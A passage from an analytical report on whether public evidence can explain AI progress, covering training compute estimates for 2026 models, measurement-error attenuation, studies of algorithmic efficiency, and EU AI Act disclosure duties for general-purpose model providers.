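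Version numbers don't reliably indicate model size either. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that Musk gave 1.5 trillion parameters for the model behind Grok 4.5. That is half the size that his earlier comparison implies for Grok 4.

### What developers have said about the 2026 models

Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 appears to have come true. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest so far, which would make it larger than GPT-4.5's. The prediction only ranked the two models, so checking it doesn't require exact compute figures. It is still unclear whether "largest" referred to FLOP or to the number of chips.

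OpenAI's statement gives much less information about whether Astra was on trend. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, fivefold annual growth would lead to about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by Astra's release in September 2026. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would need just over a year to perform that much computation in 16-bit arithmetic, or a little over six months in 8-bit. OpenAI did not say how long training took or give an upper limit on "more than 100,000 GPUs", so Astra could have been well below the trend or close to it.

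A faster trend can be ruled out. Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff as saying that each whole GPT number used to mean a hundredfold increase in compute. By that convention, GPT-6 would have needed 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The same 100,000 GPUs would take more than 60 years to perform that much computation in 16-bit arithmetic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports scores such as 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These results show that Astra is extremely capable, but they test scaling only if someone also knows what score OpenAI expected from a run of that size.

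Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute for Anthropic's Mythos. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about 10^27 FLOP. The calculation behind this estimate gives 1.3 × 10^27, assuming that Anthropic used 300 megawatts of chips for one three-month run, at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same 1.3 × 10^27 for what is "probably Mythos 5". Anthropic disclosed neither figure, and the two may well match because they rest on the same assumptions.

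These guesses matter because people have made forecasts about this threshold. You's forecast to Transformer was that a 10^27 FLOP pre-training run was unlikely before 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least that much compute before June 2027. If the LessWrong estimate is right, Anthropic did so in 2026. The organisers acknowledge that exact compute figures are often proprietary, so the outcome may depend on whose estimate they accept.

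### Costa's audit

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of whether public data could support such a forecast. The audit covers 62 selected systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa looked for systems with both an estimate of training compute and a task horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

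A task horizon measures a model's capability by how long tasks take people. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The measure is attractive for studying trends because it can keep rising as models improve, unlike a benchmark score capped at 100%.

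| Type of system | Total | Compute estimate | Task horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

More than two-thirds of the systems have a compute estimate, but only seven of those also have a task horizon. The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed model from 2026 in the sample, so any fitted relationship between compute and task horizons would come entirely from closed models released before 2026.

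Costa finds that whether an estimate is missing depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. If better reinforcement learning lengthened task horizons in 2026 without much extra compute, a line fitted to the seven older systems would not show the change, because the models needed to detect it have no compute figures. Adding more old models would not fix this.

Costa took most of the compute figures from Epoch AI, some of whose estimates are weak. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, so using those figures to study how compute affects capability would be circular. It estimated the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments about cost, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

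METR's task-horizon test also changed, from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and METR measured seven systems on both. Costa finds that each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change in the test for faster progress. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only seven systems.

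Costa selected the sample alone, so the percentages don't describe AI models in general. Costa lists four known omissions and says there may be others. The selection may also have increased the separation between the two groups. Nearly every closed system has a task horizon and every open-weight system has a compute estimate, which suggests that many systems were included because they had one figure or the other. Another researcher might find some open-weight models with both figures, which would increase the overlap but would not supply compute totals for the closed models of 2026.

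### How estimation errors flatten a trend

Suppose that a researcher has a compute estimate for every model, but each estimate contains some error. When the researcher plots capability scores against compute, overestimates push some points too far to the right and underestimates push others too far to the left. The scores don't change, so the points spread out sideways and the fitted line becomes flatter. Statisticians call this attenuation. With random errors and a large sample, its size is:

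**Fitted slope = true slope × S² ÷ (S² + E²)**

S is the standard deviation of the true compute values, a measure of how widely they vary, and E is the standard deviation of the errors. Both are on a log10 scale, where a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. If S is 0.5 and E is 0.3, the fitted slope is about 74% of its true value (0.25 ÷ 0.34). If scores really rose by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the researcher would estimate a rise of only about 7.4 points.

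An error of 0.3 means an estimate is off by a factor of two, which is good for this field. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's three confidence grades, with S still at 0.5. It assumes that each grade's range is a 90% interval and that errors are normally distributed on the log scale.

| Grade | 90% interval | E | Fitted slope as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 75% |
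| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 40% |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 23% |

Developers publish less than they used to, so estimates for recent models tend to contain larger errors. Because of these errors, a researcher who fitted separate lines to older and recent models could find a flatter slope for the recent ones, which would look like diminishing returns to compute even if the returns had not changed.

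The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to both the true compute and the scores, which won't always hold. If every estimate is double the true value, the line moves sideways but its slope stays the same. Cautious guesses, close to the typical value for similar models, may cause little attenuation. Estimates derived from benchmark scores can make the line too steep. A researcher therefore can't correct the fitted slope simply by dividing it by 0.74.

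### Do aggregate trends and open-weight models fill the gap?

One strong reply is that measuring the long-run trend doesn't require an exact figure for every model. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020, a fairly narrow 90% interval. Over a long enough period, growth that fast makes errors in individual estimates matter much less. If the standard deviation of true compute were 1 instead of 0.5, the same error of 0.3 would leave the estimated slope at 92% of the true slope. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were off by a factor of ten, the increase since GPT-3 would still be very large.

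The argument is weaker for the last year or two because the true increase is smaller and the estimates are worse. Data on chip sales can help a little. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, its ratio to those sales would double every year, which can't continue for long. This is evidence that the trend must eventually slow, but not that it slowed in 2026.

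Open-weight models provide better evidence about loss and capabilities because outsiders can test them and often calculate their compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a particularly good example. Meta's 2024 paper on the model reports that the company fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the large model's score on a set of school science questions. The model did slightly better than predicted. Meta also published the model's total FLOP, so readers know both the size of the run and its outcome, which they don't for GPT-4.

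That supports the view that scaling laws hold across developers, at least up to that size. But Llama 3.1 405B used less than a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and DeepSeek-V3 used less than a hundredth. Applying their results to the largest closed models assumes that the same relationship continues at a scale where nobody outside the companies can check it. It also assumes that closed developers use similar methods, though reinforcement learning and synthetic data have made methods harder to compare.

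The next public check on run sizes is weeks away, at the start of 2027. Epoch AI calculated that, if past trends continued, about 30 notable models would have used more than 10^26 FLOP by then. Its count includes only models whose compute it can estimate. If the count is well below 30, developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, or they may have published too little for Epoch AI to estimate the compute of some they did train.

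## Can the public record show why capabilities improved?

Even a complete record of training runs would not explain why models improve, because much of the gain can come from something other than a larger run. Six changes can raise a model's scores:

- more training compute
- better algorithms, such as a new model design or a new procedure for adjusting the parameters
- better data, through filtering, new sources or synthetic text
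- more reinforcement learning
- more inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer or make several attempts
- better tools around the model, such as web search or software that breaks a task into steps

The causes of capability improvements overlap. Reinforcement learning uses training compute, requires new sets of problems, and trains a model to write long chains of reasoning, which use more inference compute.

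Outsiders can measure the improvement itself fairly well. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a larger training run.

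### Effective compute

Researchers usually split progress into two factors:

**Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Efficiency is relative to an older method. If a new method reaches the same score with a fifth of the compute, its efficiency is 5, and a run of 10^25 FLOP using it has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor by as much as a tenfold rise in effective compute would predict. If the developer tripled its training compute, algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3.3. If it halved its training compute, they account for a factor of 20. The scores are the same in both cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much algorithms contributed without knowing the change in training compute, which most developers keep secret.

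Any error in the compute estimate also carries over in full to the estimate of algorithmic progress. If an outsider estimates that compute tripled but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be anywhere from no increase to a ninefold one. Algorithms would then account for a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 10 in a tenfold total gain.

The tenfold figure is an estimate too, because someone has to work out how much more compute would have raised the scores if the methods had stayed the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training compute:

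**C = k ln(F) + b**

C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, and b represents the quality of the methods. The slope k is how much capability increases for a given proportional increase in compute. On this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its "high" reasoning setting. With the researchers' average k of 0.168, that difference is equivalent to a 28-fold increase in effective compute.

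Epoch AI has argued that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5's run was half the size, efficiency must have risen 56-fold. That figure would be about 210-fold with the researchers' lowest value for k (0.12) and about 33-fold with their highest (0.20).

Some of this gain comes from inference compute rather than more efficient training. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, reasons at length before it answers. The formula has no term for inference compute, so "algorithmic efficiency" includes its effect, along with the effects of better data, better tools and anything else that training compute doesn't explain.

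### What the main studies found

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They extended the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens, by letting the effective number of each grow exponentially over time. They then fitted it to data on how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

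That study covers only pre-training and only models with a known parameter count and dataset size. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given time. If the companies with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit could attribute the effect of one to the other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the study's lead researchers, cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that true progress could be as much as nine times slower. It also reports a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

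The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which the researchers estimated using three families of Meta's open-weight Llama models. They chose these because models within a family share training methods and differ mainly in size. They then applied the average slope to frontier models, including closed ones whose training compute outsiders have to estimate.

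Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained their own small models, with up to 29 million parameters, instead of relying on closed ones. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements were 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

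The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. They attribute 88% of that gain, on a log scale, to the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and tokens. The main weakness is the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude for the LSTMs.

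For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) also trained their own models, combining published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better methods improved it 3.7-fold. The newest methods and data together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, based on the combined annual gain of 1.57 times that Patel and Han report. That is less than the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the two separate improvements.

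### Is there a "secret sauce"?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers have private methods that their rivals lack. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used an equation to divide each score into the effects of training compute, release period, developer and the individual model.

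They found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the small developers used for comparison. But they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed a range of chip counts and training times when it estimated the model's cost, and the figure from Mertens and colleagues is at least seven times the highest total those assumptions imply.

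The table shows how much this matters. The first column of results is from the paper. The second uses the paper's equation with 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's assumptions. Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | With 4 × 10^27 FLOP | With 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
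|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

With the higher figure, compute accounts for more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient. With the lower one, compute accounts for about three-quarters of the gain, and most of the apparent inefficiency disappears. Refitting the whole equation would change these numbers somewhat.

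Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier. This supports their finding for the models that remain, but leaving out those figures also removes many of the large closed models that the question is about.

### Why the estimates differ

The table below compares the five studies. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between their first and last periods. The table gives this as an annual rate, based on the roughly 20 months between the periods' midpoints.

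| Study | Evidence | Annual gain in efficiency | Treatment of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | Only those with known parameters and data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6 times (range 1–50) | Relies on compute estimates |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | None tested |
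| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times | Outside estimates, then a check without them |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57 times | None tested |

The two studies estimate similar annual rates of algorithmic progress, and both find that compute contributed more. They seem further apart because Mertens and colleagues emphasise compute, while the 2024 study is known for its estimate of algorithmic progress.

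Some of the remaining differences come from what each study measured. The 2024 study used loss, while the 2025 study used benchmark scores, which can also reflect reinforcement learning and reasoning. Experiments with small models miss improvements that work only at large scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four estimates, notes that the one based on retraining old designs is much lower than the others.

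Scale also affects how to divide credit between a new design and added compute. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10^23 FLOP and 30 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that adopts it and also increases its compute from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP raises effective compute 3,000-fold. If it changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 10 and the added compute a factor of 300. If it adds the compute first, the design contributes a factor of 30 and the compute a factor of 100. Both ways of dividing the credit are correct, so even full disclosure would not give a single answer.

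The choice of baseline can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers has grown about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but has stayed at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The best guess in Epoch AI's article is about tenfold a year once post-training (everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Given these ranges, algorithms could contribute much less each year than the fivefold growth in frontier training compute, or far more.

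### Reinforcement learning

None of these studies can properly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold saving from early reasoning models is based on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has put progress in post-training at 3 times a year, but called this an informal estimate and didn't explain it.

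SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, more pre-training can't explain 18 months of OpenAI's progress. SemiAnalysis attributes the progress to post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. This is the analysts' claim, not OpenAI's. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra compute and how much from better training problems or longer answers.

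### Inference compute and tools

A model's scores can rise without any change to its parameters. One way is to let it write more tokens before answering, so that it can work through intermediate steps and correct mistakes. Another is to let it try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

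If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The gain is smaller if the model can't solve some of the problems. If it has a 40% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average on one attempt is still 20%, but it solves only about 50% of the problems in ten attempts.

The tester also has to pick out the correct attempt. This is easy when software can test a program or check a proof. Otherwise, the tester can take the model's most common answer, which helps only if the correct answer comes up more often than any wrong one.

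A score should therefore be reported with the limits used in the test, such as the number of tokens and attempts allowed per question. This information is uneven in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. The study lists a reasoning limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16,000 for Claude Opus 4, but for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 it lists only "high", a setting that doesn't specify a number of tokens. Opus 4 scored barely higher than the older Sonnet, 2.26 to 2.22, but its token limit was a quarter as large. Even a token limit is only a maximum, so it doesn't show how many tokens the model used.

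A description of test conditions can be quite specific and still omit how much computation the model used. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, without tools and with grading after the contest. That description rules out help from other software, but it doesn't give the number of tokens or attempts.

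Missing data on inference compute can considerably distort estimates of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the trade-off also works in reverse, a tenfold increase in inference compute could look like a 10- to 100-fold increase in effective training compute. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on the models' inference compute. When they included these models, training compute contributed less to progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

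Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 instead measure capacity for running AI agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip does this work. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the same chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index also takes account of memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Memory matters because a chip has to read a model's parameters from it repeatedly to generate text.

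The 4.6-fold increase is in how much work the hardware could do. Developers could have used it to serve more customers, let agents work for longer or run larger models. The increase doesn't show how much inference compute any developer used for a benchmark.

Prices are no better a guide to algorithmic progress. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, but the decline partly reflects cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions.

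The software around a model makes comparisons harder still. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. A better router could raise the system's scores even if neither model improved. Many of the benchmark results that Ho and colleagues collected in 2025 came from outside sources that used different supporting software for different models.

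### How undisclosed data can change the explanation

Training data can raise a model's test score without improving it as much on other tasks. The simplest case is contamination, when test questions and their answers appear in the training data. A model that can solve 60% of a test by itself but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions will score 68%. Under the relationship that Mertens and colleagues found between compute and MMLU-Pro scores, those eight extra points would look like a 2.8-fold increase in effective compute. Developers' data summaries mostly list broad categories, so outsiders can't check whether a particular test was included.

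Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, by collecting or generating similar problems. This isn't necessarily cheating, since it may teach the model a useful skill, but the model may improve more on the test than elsewhere. In its article, Epoch AI treats this as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

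The results of even honest experiments depend on how well the data match the test. Patel and Han found that models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so the Pile's variety was probably less useful. The datasets could have ranked differently on a programming test.

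Distillation creates a larger problem because a small model can learn from a larger one whose training compute is left out of the count. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the original's training compute. Counting only the small model's training makes it look more than 30 times as efficient. But its developers needed the large model first, so this method could not have produced the same capability from scratch with 3% of the compute.

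The same problem affects one result in the "secret sauce" study. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers. That comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and distilling the original into the smaller one. Minitron's low compute total leaves out most of the training it depended on.

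The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes distilled models for this reason, but researchers can exclude only the models they know were distilled. Epoch AI's article suggests that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, some of o3's apparent efficiency came from GPT-4.5's very expensive training run.

### How far does evidence from open models carry?

Experiments with open methods and data can establish causes, which comparisons of finished models can't. Patel and Han changed only the dataset, so they knew it caused the difference. Their results are strong evidence that data quality matters a great deal for small models, and that studies that call the entire unexplained gain "algorithmic" misattribute part of it.

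The balance between data and methods could be quite different at the frontier, where training runs are much larger. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is 50 million times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more, because a large model can learn from much more text, and messier text. Many improvements in methods also serve mainly to keep very large runs stable or affordable, and experiments with small models would hardly detect those benefits. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

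Families of larger open-weight models come closer to the frontier, but the estimates based on them differ widely. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the slope from Llama 2 implies that efficiency improves 4-fold a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, a difference the researchers could not explain. Because estimates vary this much across three families from one company, applying their average to OpenAI or Anthropic is risky.

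Comparing two of OpenAI's own models doesn't require a slope from another company. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 2025 used about the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, an older version of the test that Mertens and colleagues used. Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Over the five years between the models, that compounds to about 30- to 3,000-fold. Better algorithms, better data, distillation and longer reasoning could all explain the improvement, but a larger final training run can't.

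## What does the law require developers to disclose, and to whom?

Some governments can obtain figures that outsiders have to estimate. The European Union requires developers to record each model's training compute, training time and energy use, and its regulators can ask to see the record but must keep it confidential. American states have mostly required developers to publish information about safety and data, even when training compute determines which models a law covers.

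### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that offer models capable of many different tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. A provider has up to four disclosure duties.

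| Duty | Models covered | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Same as above | Those companies |
| Summary of training content | All | The public |
| Notification of systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |

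These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on sale by then, such as Grok 4, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. With 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, OpenAI could face a fine of up to about $390 million. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

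### What regulators and customers receive

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain. It includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the number of data points used in training, the computational resources ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". These are most of the figures missing from current model cards.

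A developer that does not know a model's energy use can report an estimate based on the computing resources used, as *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains. A regulator couldn't then use the energy figure to check the compute figure, because the energy figure is derived from it. The Commission has the power to set standard measurement methods. Without them, two companies could count different equipment and both comply.

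Customers that build products on a model receive much less. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data, but not training compute, training time or energy use. A software company that pays OpenAI to use its models therefore has no legal right to know how much electricity was used to train them. Trade secret protections apply even to the information that is on the list.

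Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers both sets of documentation and includes a form that shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. Developers enter training compute in FLOP and training energy in megawatt-hours, both for the authorities only. They fill in the form in advance but send the authorities their part only when asked.

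xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that its documentation is adequate. The Act still requires the same information from companies that don't sign.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of a small open model may therefore not have to give regulators a FLOP figure, although outsiders can often estimate one from the number of parameters and a published token count.

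### How the 10^25 FLOP threshold works

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it, according to Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The total is cumulative, so reinforcement learning and other later training count as well as pre-training. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A developer near the threshold could therefore be unsure whether it has crossed it, but the margin hardly matters for the largest models, such as Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 50 times the threshold.

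A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A company that has planned a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training finishes. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means some account of its compute. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size.

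The guidelines also account for developers keeping their training compute secret. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

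The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list does not have to include training compute, and an entry would not prove that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can also add a model below that threshold for its capabilities or reach. If a developer confirmed that its model was listed because of compute, readers still could not tell whether training had used just over 10^25 FLOP or 10^27.

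Knowing that a model exceeds the threshold also becomes less informative as developers train more large models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 to 80 notable models would have used more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections count each large training run once. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counts each released version separately would count more models.

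### The public summary of training content

The public summary is the only one of the four duties that produces a public document. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that all providers must publish one using the Commission's template. The summary must cover public and private datasets, pages collected from the web, user data and synthetic data. Providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they collected web pages from, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The template has no field for training compute, training time or energy use.

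Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the organisation proposed exact figures for the size and composition of each dataset, but the AI Office chose broad ranges. One of those ranges is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), published in March, provided the first systematic evidence of how developers met the duty. The researchers looked for summaries in January, about five months after the duty took effect. They first searched the websites, model pages and technical reports of six well-known developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found no summaries. A wider search found four summaries from other developers, plus a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary under the Act.

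The researchers graded the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the developer had named a contact or described its web crawler. "Transparency" measured how clear and complete the information was, and "usefulness" measured how easily someone could find, understand and act on it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
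| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

These grades measure how completely a developer filled in the form, not whether its answers were true. They can also favour a developer with little to report. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, so many of the questions did not apply. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and has until August 2027 to publish a summary, so its low score isn't evidence that it broke the law. Even so, some of its answers were clearly inadequate. It answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows laws on personal information.

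The missing summaries are stronger evidence than the grades, although the researchers could have overlooked a document that was hard to find. OpenAI and Google told Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, which supports the finding that summaries were missing. Open Future had pointed out in December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had acknowledged the duty by signing the Code of Practice. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the large companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission couldn't yet punish them. The four smaller developers had shown that a company could complete the form without a large legal department.

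Most of the large developers published summaries once enforcement was close. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 by early December, including at least one from each of the six developers that had none in January. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but couldn't find one for, up from 20 in August. Missing summaries made up about 37% of the combined total in December, slightly more than the 34% in August. The lists are preliminary, and some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

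Google accounts for 14 of the missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. IBM also accounts for four, although it had the highest score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. It is sometimes unclear whether a model needs its own summary. OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be lawful if both come from the same base model.

The summaries from leading developers are much less detailed than those from small open projects. Every evaluated summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI received a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. In August, the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages the developer might have used. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have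 since joined MiniMax in publishing summaries, but Alibaba and Moonshot appear on neither of the lab's lists.

### What changed in 2026

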